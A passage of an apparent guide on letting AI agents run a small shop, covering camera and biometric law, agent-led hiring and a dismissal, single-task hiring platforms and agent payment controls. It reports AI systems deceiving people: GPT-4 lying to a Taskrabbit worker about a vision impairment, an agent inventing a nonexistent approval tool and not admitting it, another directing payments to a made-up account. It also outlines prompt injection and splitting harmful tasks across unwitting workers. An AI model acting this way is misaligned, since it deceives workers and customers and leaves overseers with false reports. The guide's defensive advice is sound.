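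Two decisions show how much the purpose of filming employees matters. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights accepted ten days of hidden filming at the tills of a Spanish supermarket because the manager had good reason to suspect serious theft. In December 2024 the French data protection authority fined a property company €40,000 for continuously recording video and sound of its employees and using software to measure their supposed inactivity. Using an agent to look for idle employees on camera is much closer to the French case.

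The GDPR sets stricter rules for face recognition because it treats biometric data that identifies a person as a special category. An employer in the EU would generally need explicit consent for a project like Bengt's, and an employee's consent might not count as freely given if it was exchanged for an Amazon purchase.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work from biometric data, such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). Asking an agent whether a clerk looks bored or friendly could therefore be illegal, while asking whether a shelf is empty is not. A general-purpose model may comment on someone's mood without being asked, which is another reason to restrict it to a fixed list of answers. Before the ban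 took effect, a maker of office booths was reported to have explored measuring workers' stress, and the employment lawyer Donna Ballman told Fortune (2024) that a great deal was wrong with the idea.

The strictest biometric law in the United States is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which covers scans of face geometry but not ordinary photographs. Before scanning someone's face, a business must publish a retention policy, tell the person in writing why and for how long it will use the scan, and get a written release. People can sue without proving harm, for $1,000 if the business was negligent or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of the same person count as one violation. The law protects customers as well as employees, so a shop that scanned 2,000 visitors without a release could owe $2 million even at the lower rate.

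California has no general ban on cameras at work, but employers may not record employees in restrooms, locker rooms or changing rooms without a court order. Its rule on confidential conversations covers a camera's microphone as well as phone calls, so a shop should switch the microphone off. The state's privacy law gives employees rights over their data, but it mostly applies to businesses with more than about $26 million in annual revenue or data on at least 100,000 people or households. Since January 2026, covered businesses have had to assess the risks before using automated systems to judge employees' performance from systematic observation. Laws on automated employment decisions may add duties if the images affect someone's job.

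### Which images are worth taking

Checking deliveries is the best reason to give an agent a camera. An image of the delivery shelf would reveal a missing parcel that nobody has reported, without showing any people. A camera could check stock in a similar way. *Hashed & Salted*, a newsletter from the law firm Loeb & Loeb, points out that cameras with object detection can alert employees to gaps on the shelves.

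Monitoring for theft and safety is harder, because the images have to show people. Walmart has tried body cameras to protect employees from violent shoppers, and employees may welcome a record of what a customer did to them. Eric Brown, a management consultant, told Fortune (2024) that some employees might see the cameras as a sign of distrust, and that managers may rely too much on footage that "doesn't capture everything". Relying too much on footage is an even greater concern with an agent, because it can't walk over to see what the camera missed.

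A small shop could start with these settings and adjust them to local law:

| Purpose | Area | When the agent gets an image | How long to keep it | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | Shelves | Before opening and after closing | 7 days | None in view |
| Deliveries | Delivery shelf | When a parcel is due | Until the time for complaints ends | None in view |
| Safety | Exits and walkways | Every hour | 24 hours, unless there is a hazard | Blurred |
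| Theft | Door and till | Never; a person reviews the recording | 72 hours, longer after an incident | Visible to that person |
| Judging employees | None | Never | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The harness has to blur faces before the image reaches the model. In a shop with two employees, though, blurring hides very little from the agent because the rota shows who was working. Pointing the camera away from the counter, or blacking out that part of the image, works better.

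The shop also needs to control who looks at stored images. The U.S. House of Representatives (2025) requires the operators of its own security cameras to store recordings securely, follow a retention schedule, and log every time someone views or releases a recording. The shop can apply the same rules to both people and agents.

Employees and customers should know about the agent as well as the camera. A sign at the door could read:

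> "Security cameras record this shop. An AI system checks some still images for stock, deliveries and blocked exits. It does not identify people or judge employees. [Name] can answer questions at [phone number]."

The staff handbook should add what each camera covers and how long the shop keeps the images. It should also let an employee see any image used against them before a manager acts on it, because the employee may be the only person who can explain what it shows.

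## Letting the agent hire, manage and dismiss people

An agent that sees an empty shelf through a camera needs a person to fill it. It can find and manage that person through the channels it already has, by posting an advertisement, reading the applications, interviewing people on a call and later sending them tasks in a chat program. The operator has to decide which of these steps the agent may complete alone, because somebody can lose a job through a mistake, and the employer is legally responsible for the mistake whether a person or an agent made it.

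### How Luna filled the jobs

Luna wrote the advertisement for a store operations associate and set the pay and location. According to NBC News, the only benefit it offered at first was a discount on merchandise. US federal law doesn't oblige an employer with fewer than 50 full-time workers to provide health insurance, so this was probably legal. But an agent that writes a job advertisement is making promises in the operator's name, so a person should set the pay range and benefits and leave only the wording to the agent.

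More than 100 people applied, by Luna's own count. Luna immediately rejected many of them, including students who wanted part-time work, because they had no retail experience. The founders told Good Morning America that they saw Luna pass over people with a strong understanding of AI whom they would have expected to do well, but that they did not intervene. Requiring retail experience was reasonable for a shop, but nobody checked how Luna applied the requirement, and wrongly rejected applicants rarely complain.

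Reading a sample of the rejections takes little time. Suppose the agent rejects 80 people, and 8 of them deserved an interview. A person who reads 10 rejections picked at random has about a 67% chance of finding at least one of the 8. This only works if the operator writes down the criteria beforehand and the agent logs a reason for each rejection.

Luna interviewed about 20 people over Google Meet, with its camera off and without volunteering that it was AI. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that the calls lasted five to fifteen minutes, and Petersson told Good Morning America that some applicants got an offer "after like three minutes". An offer made during a call may bind the operator before anyone has had time to approve it. The agent should end every interview with a fixed sentence saying that the decision will come by email, and the harness should hold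 that email until a person approves it.

The shop opened with two employees, and Luna later hired at least one more. One of the first two, Felix Johnson, told NBC News that he had been wary of the advertisement because Indeed has a lot of AI scams.

Finding a painter for the walls went worse, because Luna tried to hire one in Afghanistan. NBC News suggests it had trouble with the country menu on Taskrabbit, while The Next Web attributes the mistake to a menu on Yelp. Afghanistan comes first in most alphabetical lists of countries, so either explanation is plausible. A person would have noticed the mistake immediately, and the harness could have caught it by comparing the worker's location with the shop's address.

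Applicants can deceive the agent too. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged several people over a scheme that used stolen American identities to place North Korean computer workers at more than 300 US companies. A shop faces less of this risk when it hires a clerk, who has to turn up in person, than when it hires a remote worker, such as a bookkeeper, after only a call with an agent. US employers already have to examine a new employee's identity and work documents within three business days of the start date, and a person should do this face to face.

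### What larger trials of AI interviews found

Luna's interviews are too few to show whether an AI interviewer helps to pick good workers. The best evidence is Jabarian and Henkel's 2025 field experiment with about 70,000 people who applied through a recruitment firm for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between them. Most applicants who had a choice preferred the AI. Human recruiters made the hiring decision in every group, using the interview and a standard test.

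About 9.7% of the applicants interviewed by the AI received an offer, compared with 8.7% of those interviewed by a person, an increase of 12%. Job starts rose by 18%, and the number of people still in the job after 30 days rose by 17%, so people who started after an AI interview stayed at about the same rate as the others. Applicants were about equally satisfied with both kinds of interview, and reports of gender discrimination were nearly half lower with the AI. Of those interviewed by the AI, about 5% ended the interview because they were talking to an AI, and technical problems affected another 7%.

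*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) compared AI interviews with ordinary résumé screening by randomly assigning 37,000 applicants for a junior programming job to one or the other. Human interviewers then assessed the candidates who got through, without knowing which method had selected them. About 53% of those selected by AI interview passed, against 29% of those selected by résumé, though the margin of error was wide and some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the AI interviewer. The AI also tended to choose younger applicants with less experience. Age is a protected characteristic, so an operator should check for this effect before relying on the higher pass rate.

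A person made the final choice in both trials. The results support letting an agent ask the questions and write up the answers, but Luna did much more than that. Neither trial covered shop work, and both still need to be replicated with other employers.

### Instructions and pay

Luna was a lenient manager. A clerk told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". According to Andon Labs' count, reported by the Japanese news site TechFeed, Luna and the café's agent, Mona, approved all 26 requests for time off and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals.

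A lenient agent can also break the law. Luna left some shifts without staff and approved a rota in which somebody worked seven days in a row. California generally requires extra pay for the seventh consecutive day in a working week, and Andon Labs would owe it even if Luna did not take the rule into account. The harness can check each rota against fixed limits on hours and rest before the staff see it.

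Employees also need authority to act when the agent fails. The Next Web describes how John Torous and Jill Noorily, of Beth Israel Deaconess's digital psychiatry division, tried to buy something at the shop in June while Luna was offline. The clerk couldn't take their money because nobody had authorised the clerk to do so. Written instructions should cover this case and name a person employees can contact with complaints about the agent.

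SFist reported in April that Luna was also paying female employees less than male employees. There may be a lawful explanation. For example, NBC News gives Johnson's title as store lead, and a lead usually earns more. But California's equal-pay law requires the employer to show that experience, seniority or another legitimate factor explains the whole difference, and an agent's account of its reasons, written afterwards, is weak evidence of that. If a person fixes the rate for each role before the interviews, the agent can't vary it by applicant.

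### The dismissal

Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers*, reported for TIME on 14 August that Luna had fired an employee. Andon Labs published an account based on its logs. The dismissal happened in July, according to 凤凰网's *人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), a Chinese summary of the TIME article. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and the shop opened 68 minutes late on a day when the employee was working alone.

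1. Six days before hiring the employee, Luna wrote a staff handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal.
2. Luna lost track of the handbook. It recorded 6 of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. The employee also bought snacks with the company card after Luna had withdrawn its permission, and on another day Luna wrote "STOP" when the employee was about to leave the shop with nobody in it.
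3. Andon Labs told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the rules and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit", as The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the prompt.
4. Luna found the handbook and proposed a warning. TechFeed describes this as a verbal warning, and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* as a formal one.
5. Staff at Andon Labs told Luna that there had already been several formal talks with the employee, including a written warning.
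6. Luna went through the whole record and recommended dismissal, citing lateness, spending, ignored instructions and unreliability. As an alternative it offered a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.
7. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised them to do it in a conversation.

The accounts differ on who gave the employee the earlier warnings. The Next Web says that Luna itself issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. But in step 4 Luna proposed a first warning, and people had to tell it about the previous ones. So people at Andon Labs probably gave the formal warnings, while Luna sent reminders and organised the training. The employee may have had trouble telling which of these messages put their job at risk.

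A simple counter in the harness would have worked better than the agent's memory. The harness can compare each employee's clock-in times with the rota and, after the third unexcused late arrival, send the record and the handbook rule to a person. This employee was late so often that the harness would have done this after about four shifts.

### Who decided

Andon Labs said this was, to its knowledge, the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee. Barmann thought the people behind the project had led Luna to the decision. The steps that led to the firing support Barmann's account more than the company's.

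| Step | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Wrote the rule | Luna |
| Noticed that the lateness needed action | Andon Labs |
| Gave the formal warnings | Probably Andon Labs |
| Recommended dismissal | Luna, after two prompts |
| Approved it and told the employee | Andon Labs |

If Andon Labs had said nothing, the employee would very likely still have been working there in August. Without Luna, Andon Labs might well have dismissed the employee anyway, and sooner, because it had already seen the problem and given warnings. Petersson himself said that a human manager would have acted much earlier. Andon Labs also suggested an answer to Luna when it asked whether the employee was "really the right fit".

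Luna still did more than paperwork. It could have stuck to its proposal of a warning, and its recommendation gave the people who approved it a written justification. Shops where the reviewers know less than Andon Labs did have reason to be careful, because a reviewer who has never met the employee and reads only the agent's summary has little basis for disagreeing with it.

Andon Labs later gave the same case to seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, and GPT-5.6 Terra never did. In a separate test, GPT-4o, an older model that critics had found too eager to please, chose dismissal in 20% of runs. The company concluded that stronger models would make the same decision as Luna and that weaker ones would hesitate. Three runs are too few to show much about any one model, since a model that recommends dismissal 70% of the time would do so all three times in about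 a third of tests. The replays also used a record that people had helped to complete, so they don't show whether any model would have raised the matter unprompted.

The choice of model can determine whether somebody keeps a job. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened. The Star and TechFeed report that it ran on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal, though The Next Web says it was still Sonnet. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows the shop's tablet in December with the name Claude Fable 5.2. The employees have therefore worked under several models, all called Luna. Before changing models, an operator should test the new one on a few old personnel cases and compare its answers with those of the current model.

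Petersson told Inc. that developers increasingly train models to be ruthless and follow goals, and that people may not want to live with AI bosses like that. Luna was too lenient, but a later model could be too harsh while operating under the same name and with the same permissions.

### Choosing the replacement

Luna was even less careful when it looked for a successor. Its preferred candidate had changed jobs often and missed the first interview. Andon Labs replayed this decision with the same seven models, and they recommended hiring the candidate in all 21 runs. The models treated the many previous jobs as a sign of broad experience.

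Andon Labs then reminded the models of the trouble with the dismissed employee, and in 18 of the 21 runs they changed their advice to checking references first. Luna couldn't reach any of the candidate's references. It held a paid trial shift anyway and recommended the hire again, as did the models in 17 of the 21 replays. The candidate was turned down only because Andon Labs had made one successful reference check a condition of the job. A vote among several models would not have helped, since they all made the same mistake.

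These cases suggest a way to divide the work in a small shop:

| Step | What the agent does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Advertise | Writes the text | Sets pay, hours and benefits |
| Screen | Applies written criteria and logs its reasons | Reads a sample of rejections |
| Interview | Asks everyone the same questions | Meets anyone the shop wants to hire |
| Contract | Fills in an approved form | Checks documents and a reference, then signs |
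| Instruct | Assigns tasks within fixed working hours | Hears complaints |
| Pay | Adds up the hours | Approves the payroll |
| Correct | Reports each breach with its date | Hears the employee's side and decides on a warning |
| Dismiss | Assembles the record | Decides, and tells the employee |

Whoever handles a dismissal in California also needs the final pay ready, because the employer owes the worker all unpaid wages immediately. A deliberate delay can cost the employer up to 30 further days of the worker's pay. The state lets most employers dismiss people without giving a reason, but a handbook that promises warnings first can become part of the employment contract, so an agent that writes a handbook may commit the operator to keeping such promises.

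### Hiring somebody for a single task

A shop may need a person for only an hour. Bengt, the agent in Andon Labs' office, hired a worker for a short job like this, to assemble a gym. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents hire such workers directly. People list their skills, location and hourly rate, and an agent can search the list, post a task and pay for it through software, without clicking through web pages.

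Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could get a Taskrabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4 came up with a lie on its own, replying that it had a vision impairment. A researcher had suggested Taskrabbit and operated the website for the model, although people often retell the story as if GPT-4 hired the worker by itself.

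On RentAHuman, far more people signed up to work than agents offered work. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta, 2026) analysed 303 tasks posted there and found that only 99 (33%) came through the software channels that agents use. People may have posted most of the rest by hand. Some tasks were plainly abusive, including impersonating somebody, getting past identity checks and manipulating social media, at a median price of $25 per worker. Seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 of the 303 tasks with only one false alarm, but the site had no such screening at the time.

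Mehta counted what people and agents posted, not the work people completed. Reece Rogers (2026), reporting for Wired, tried to get work on the site and earned nothing. Nobody hired him at $20 an hour or at $5. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic, but the delivery turned out to be publicity for an AI start-up, and the agent kept messaging him when he hesitated. One reporter's experience in the site's early days can't show how many tasks people have completed since, but it is consistent with the surplus of workers.

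### When each task looks harmless

The abusive tasks in Mehta's sample were at least recognisable as abusive. A more serious danger is a harmful job split into parts that each look innocent. One person collects a parcel, another photographs an entrance and a third delivers an envelope. Because none of them knows about the others, they have no reason to refuse their part of a job they would turn down as a whole.

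Criminals used this method long before there were AI agents. In reshipping fraud, people who think they have an ordinary job at home receive and forward parcels of goods bought with stolen cards. In 2017, two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died. Both said they had believed they were taking part in a prank for a video show.

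An agent makes this easier because it can write to dozens of workers at once and give each a plausible reason. A prompt injection could also lead a shop's agent to post one of the parts, even if the shop's operator isn't malicious. When several copies of an agent run in parallel, each may handle one worker and treat the task as routine because it doesn't have the whole plan.

Workers can't protect themselves well against this, so the checks have to be made by somebody who can see all the tasks together. A platform can group tasks by the account that pays for them. An operator can have the harness put the business's name and the purpose of the work on every task, and keep them all in one log. A person should approve any task that involves photographing a stranger or a stranger's building, handling identity documents, opening an account or receiving goods for somebody else. A dishonest operator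 could still state a false purpose, but the worker would then have a name and a written statement to give to the police.

### The formal employer and contractors

An agent isn't a legal person, so it can't be the formal employer. At Andon Market, the employer is Andon Labs. Fortune reports that the company also built in fair wages and legal protections, and because it guarantees the pay, a mistake by Luna doesn't by itself leave an employee unpaid. If a business copied the shop without this arrangement, a court would still treat the business as the employer, since it benefits from the work and its agent gives the orders.

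A contractor runs a separate business and has fewer rights than an employee. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the business can show all of the following:

- the worker is free from its control in doing the work;
- the work is outside its usual business;
- the worker has an independent trade of the same kind.

The painter of the mural probably meets all three conditions, because the shop doesn't sell murals and the painter works for many customers. A clerk who serves customers on Luna's rota meets none of them, whatever the contract calls him. People hired for single tasks fall in between, and the agent's behaviour can change their status. An agent can easily send instructions every ten minutes and ask for a photograph of each stage, but the more it does so, the more control the operator exercises. In California, deliberate misclassification can cost $5,000 to $25,000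 per violation. The operator should therefore have the agent specify the result and the deadline, and leave the method to the contractor.

### The rules on automated employment decisions

| Place and rule | Date | What it asks of an employer |
|---|---|---|
| EU: General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | Since 25 May 2018 | No purely automated decision with serious effects on a person, with few exceptions |
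| EU: AI Act, high-risk rules | 2 August 2026, postponed to 2 December 2027 | Competent human oversight, stored logs and notice to workers |
| EU: Platform Work Directive | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | A person must decide before a work platform closes a worker's account |
| California: civil-rights regulations | Since 1 October 2025 | No discrimination through automated systems; records kept for four years |
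| California: privacy regulations | 1 January 2027 | Notice and, in some cases, a right to opt out; larger businesses only |
| New York City: Local Law 144 | Enforced since 5 July 2023 | A yearly independent bias audit and notice to applicants |

The EU AI Act classes systems that choose applicants, assign tasks on the basis of behaviour or help decide on dismissals as high-risk. The European Commission proposed postponing the duties for these systems in November 2025, and in spring 2026 Parliament and the Council both supported a delay until December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions, already protects applicants. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if somebody else relies heavily on it. An employer who approves whatever the agent recommends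 may therefore be breaking the rule.

California's civil-rights regulations apply to employers with five or more employees. They cover systems that help a person decide, so they apply to Luna's screening even if a person approves the final decision. A state bill on AI managers, Senator Jerry McNerney's "No Robo Bosses" bill, would also have required human oversight of promotions, demotions, discipline and firing, according to Fortune (2025). The kind of human oversight that Andon Labs exercised over its July dismissal would probably have satisfied the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, and McNerney introduced a new version, SB 947, in 2026. Employers in California should check its current status before they give an agent any part in discipline.

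New York City's law covers hiring and promotion but not dismissal. It applies to tools that replace a person's judgement or substantially assist it, and employers must tell applicants at least ten business days before using one. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation. Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

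Ordinary discrimination law applies everywhere in the United States, and it has produced the clearest cases so far. In 2023 iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, paid $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its software had automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. *From Hire to Fire*, an article in a University of Miami law review, describes the case of Derek Mobley, a man over forty who applied for more than 100 jobs through systems made by the software company Workday and got none of them. A court let his claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. He claims disparate impact, meaning that a method that looks neutral disadvantages one group, so he doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to exclude older people.

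### Testing for disparate impact

US regulators have used the four-fifths rule as a simple first test for disparate impact since 1978. It compares each group's pass rate at a step with the highest pass rate of any group. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

Suppose 100 people apply for jobs at a shop, 60 from group A and 40 from group B, and the agent invites 14 from group A and 6 from group B to interview.

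- Group A's rate is 14 ÷ 60 = 23.3%.
- Group B's rate is 6 ÷ 40 = 15%.
- The ratio is 15 ÷ 23.3 = 0.64.

This ratio is well below 0.8, so the operator should find out why. It doesn't prove discrimination, because with so few applicants the gap could be due to chance. If the agent had chosen 20 of the 100 people by lottery, group B would have received six interviews or fewer about 22% of the time. Two more invitations for group B would have raised the ratio to 0.86, which passes the test. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, a lottery would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 tries, and chance would no longer be a good explanation.

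A shop that hires twice a year will never have enough applicants for the test to be conclusive. A better option is to test the agent directly, by giving it pairs of applications that are identical except for a name, an age or a gap in employment, and comparing its answers. Fifty pairs cost very little to run, no applicant has to wait for the result, and the operator can repeat the test whenever the model changes.

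Applying the four-fifths rule also requires data that the agent shouldn't see. An operator can ask applicants for their sex, age and ethnicity on a separate voluntary form, which the harness hides from the model and uses only for the count.

### The café and Swedish labour inspection

The agent at the Stockholm café posted job listings, screened résumés, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers by itself, according to Fortune. Swedish labour law is stricter than California's, and inspections in Sweden cover things that a shop's agent may never have recorded.

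Sweden's Work Environment Authority inspects workplaces and deals with the employer, so Andon Labs has to answer for what Mona does. Inspectors want to know how the employer looks for risks, who is responsible for removing them, and whether the staff have had a say. In a café the risks include burns, heavy lifting, working alone, and stress from too many or unclear instructions. An agent can keep the list of risks up to date, but somebody with the authority to spend money and stop the work has to visit, because the agent can't feel that the floor is slippery.

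The authority can order an employer to correct a fault and can attach a fine to the order. The operator should therefore ensure that official letters reach a person, even those that arrive in the agent's mailbox. If the agent answered an inspector with an invented risk assessment, it would make matters worse. Mona did something similar when it sent the police a sketch of a street it had never seen.

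Dismissal is harder in Sweden too. After a probation period of up to six months, an employer needs objective grounds and usually has to show that the employee knew the job was at risk. It generally can't rely only on events it has known about for more than two months. An agent like Luna, which records late arrivals and then forgets them, could weaken the employer's case, because a court might decide that the employer knew about everything in the log.

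## Letting the agent spend money

A shop has to pay its suppliers, contractors and landlord as well as its staff. An agent can make most of these payments, but the operator first has to choose how it will pay, set spending limits, and find out who loses the money if a payment goes wrong. Spending limits don't prevent every loss, because an agent can also lose money by selling goods too cheaply.

### Four ways to pay

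| Means | Limits the operator can set | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared company card | The credit limit and little else | Freezing the card stops everyone who uses it |
| Virtual card | Amount, type of merchant, expiry date | The merchant type describes the seller, not the goods |
| Separate bank account | The balance, and often a list of approved payees | A completed transfer is hard to get back |
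| Payment system made for agents | Amount, payee, goods and dates, in some systems | Few sellers accept one so far |

A virtual card is a card number that an issuer creates for a particular use, usually without a plastic card. An operator can create one for each supplier, so that a thief who steals one number can't spend the money budgeted for the others. The issuer can refuse payments above a set amount, after a set date or to the wrong type of merchant, which it identifies by a four-digit code for the seller's main trade. A card restricted to office supplies would block an airline ticket but might still pay for a $900 chair. The restriction helps even less at a marketplace that sells everything under one code. An expiry date can help limit charges from subscriptions that the agent starts and doesn't cancel.

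Landlords and some suppliers accept only bank transfers. To pay them, the operator can open a second account without an overdraft, transfer in enough for the month's bills, and give the agent access only to that account. The agent then can't lose more than the balance.

A shared company card is easiest to set up, but it has the drawbacks of any account an agent shares with people. Virtual cards and a small separate account can work well for a small shop, since sellers already accept card payments and transfers.

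### How much a limit leaves at risk

The most an agent can lose is its daily spending limit times the number of days before somebody stops it, or its whole budget if that is smaller. If the limit is $1,500 a day and somebody stops it after three days, the shop can lose up to $4,500. A single cap of $100,000, like the one Petersson described for Luna, puts all $100,000 at risk at once.

| Limit | Found after 1 day | After 3 days | After 30 days |
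|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 a day | $1,500 | $4,500 | $45,000 |
| $1,500 a day and $5,000 a month | $1,500 | $4,500 | $5,000 |
| $100,000 in total | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The real figure can be somewhat higher. Many daily limits reset at midnight, so a fault that starts on Monday evening and lasts until Thursday evening spans four calendar days and could cost $6,000. The shop may also owe money for orders that the agent has placed but not yet paid for.

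Finding problems sooner reduces the risk as much as lowering the limit does, and it doesn't block any good purchases. Many card issuers can send an alert for every payment. If the owner reads the alerts each evening, the $4,500 in the example falls to $1,500.

### A purchase with signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is designed to limit both what an agent buys and how much it spends. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates the current version, 0.2, to 28 April 2026. Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, and added support for purchases made while the buyer is away.

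The protocol relies on mandates, which are digitally signed permissions. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and the seller, and a Payment Mandate covers the money. Either can be open (containing only conditions) or closed (authorising one finished purchase). *Agents of Commerce* describes the 2025 version and uses older terms, such as "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".

Suppose the owner of a shop wants twelve candles from either of two suppliers for no more than $150. Following the steps in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the purchase would go like this:

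1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate with the candles and the two suppliers, and an open Payment Mandate with the $150 limit.
2. A screen run by ordinary software, with no language model involved, shows the owner these conditions. She confirms with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates. They also contain the agent's public key, so that nobody else can use them. The owner can now leave.
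3. The agent fills a basket at one of the suppliers. The supplier signs the basket, which fixes the goods and the price.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this basket and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the basket, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed an item or a price.
5. The company that holds the owner's card details checks the Payment Mandates against her conditions. If they match, it issues a payment token, a substitute for the card number that works only for this purchase.
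6. The supplier checks the Checkout Mandates in the same way and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks the Payment Mandates again.
7. The supplier and the processor return signed receipts.

If the owner is present, she approves the final basket herself, so open mandates are unnecessary. When she is away, a supplier that is unsure whether its goods meet her conditions can require her to come back and confirm.

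The conditions can be narrow. In one example from the documentation, an agent may buy one pair of sneakers from one merchant for up to $200, and the permission to choose them expires after an hour. Other conditions can set a total budget or the dates on which the agent may pay.

### What the signatures prove

The mandates and receipts are evidence that somebody approved certain conditions and that the purchase met them. This helps if the owner later denies authorising the order, or if the supplier claims that she agreed to a higher price. They don't show that the purchase was wise. Mona could have had a valid mandate for the 120 eggs it ordered for a café with no stove. The signatures also don't show that the owner read the screen before she touched the sensor.

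AP2's documentation assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, and treats every language model in the process as a possible attacker. An injected message could still make the agent choose a bad product, but the checks in steps 5 and 6 would keep the purchase within the owner's conditions. A mandate for twelve candles from two suppliers leaves an attacker very little to gain, far less than one for "stock" from anyone, up to $5,000.

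In one variant of the protocol, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key, so the proof is only as reliable as that company's claim that the owner agreed. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids agents to use one open mandate for several purchases, but the documentation permits card networks and payment companies to reject such attempts without requiring them to. Before relying on the protocol, an operator should ask its payment company whether it rejects them.

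### Visa, Mastercard and OpenAI in late 2026

The large card networks support agent payments, but few people use them yet. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa had nearly 50 live AI partners in October and expected to double that number within months. Its chief executive still called the business "very small" compared with the rest of the company, which processed 281 billion transactions in a year. Research that Mastercard cited in July put agents' share of online purchases at 0.4% by number and 0.2% by value, so the average agent purchase was about half the size of the average online purchase. Visa expects automatic invoice payments between businesses to be among the first uses to catch on, which would suit a shop that pays suppliers.

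PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported that Mastercard announced a partnership with OpenAI this autumn. Mastercard wants agents to pay with tokens that stand for a card the customer has already chosen, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance group that is developing the common standard, which builds on contributions from Google and Mastercard.

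In autumn 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout with the payment company Stripe, which issued a token limited to one seller and one basket. OpenAI "quickly pivoted away" from this, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). On 13 November 2026, it released a replacement, ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Stripe is now one of several payment companies that OpenAI works with.

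In ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase and confirms with a check such as Face ID. The card network then issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date. OpenAI promises in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) that the agent never has access to the real card details. This protects the card number well, but a person who approves a dozen purchases a day may stop reading the details, as users of Anthropic's programming agent did with its requests. Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026) that OpenAI expects users to eventually set limits by amount, category or period and leave the purchases to the agent.

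A shop can't rely on the Wallet for its purchasing yet. It is open only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, and some sellers refuse agents. Amazon stops them from buying on its site, and United Airlines said in November that it would block them from booking tickets. Fraud filters can also reject a legitimate purchase because an agent made it. An operator should therefore test an agent's payments with every important supplier before the shop depends on those payments.

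### Three ways to lose money

An agent can misjudge a purchase or a price even when nobody has misled it. A customer can talk it into a bad deal just by asking for one. Somebody can also steal from it by lying about who they are or by injecting instructions. These problems need different safeguards.

| Problem | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Bad judgement | Buying metal cubes to sell below cost | The harness compares each price with the cost |
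| Persuasion | Discounts for anyone who asks | Fixed limits on discounts, credit and refunds |
| Theft | $5 laptops for an impostor | Identity checks, and approval for unusual orders |

### Bad judgement

In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office. The agent, called Claudius, made many mistakes without any pressure from customers. When metal cubes became popular, Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes to sell at a loss. A customer also offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

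For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into a made-up account on the payment service Venmo. Anyone who did this could have sent money to a stranger. A shop can avoid the problem by having the harness insert the payment link, so that the model never writes account details.

Agents can also falsely claim that a payment control exists. In Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), an agent running on GPT-5 described a tool that filled an Amazon basket and then waited for a person to place the order. The tool didn't exist, but the agent gave its name and inputs, and did not admit making it up when threatened with shutdown. An operator who wants to know which payments need approval should check the harness's settings rather than ask the agent.

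A spending cap does little to prevent bad judgement, as Mona's orders at the Stockholm café show. Mona ordered 120 eggs, and when the staff explained that they couldn't boil them, it suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly. According to the Andon Labs account that Willison quotes, the baristas put such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, along with 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves.

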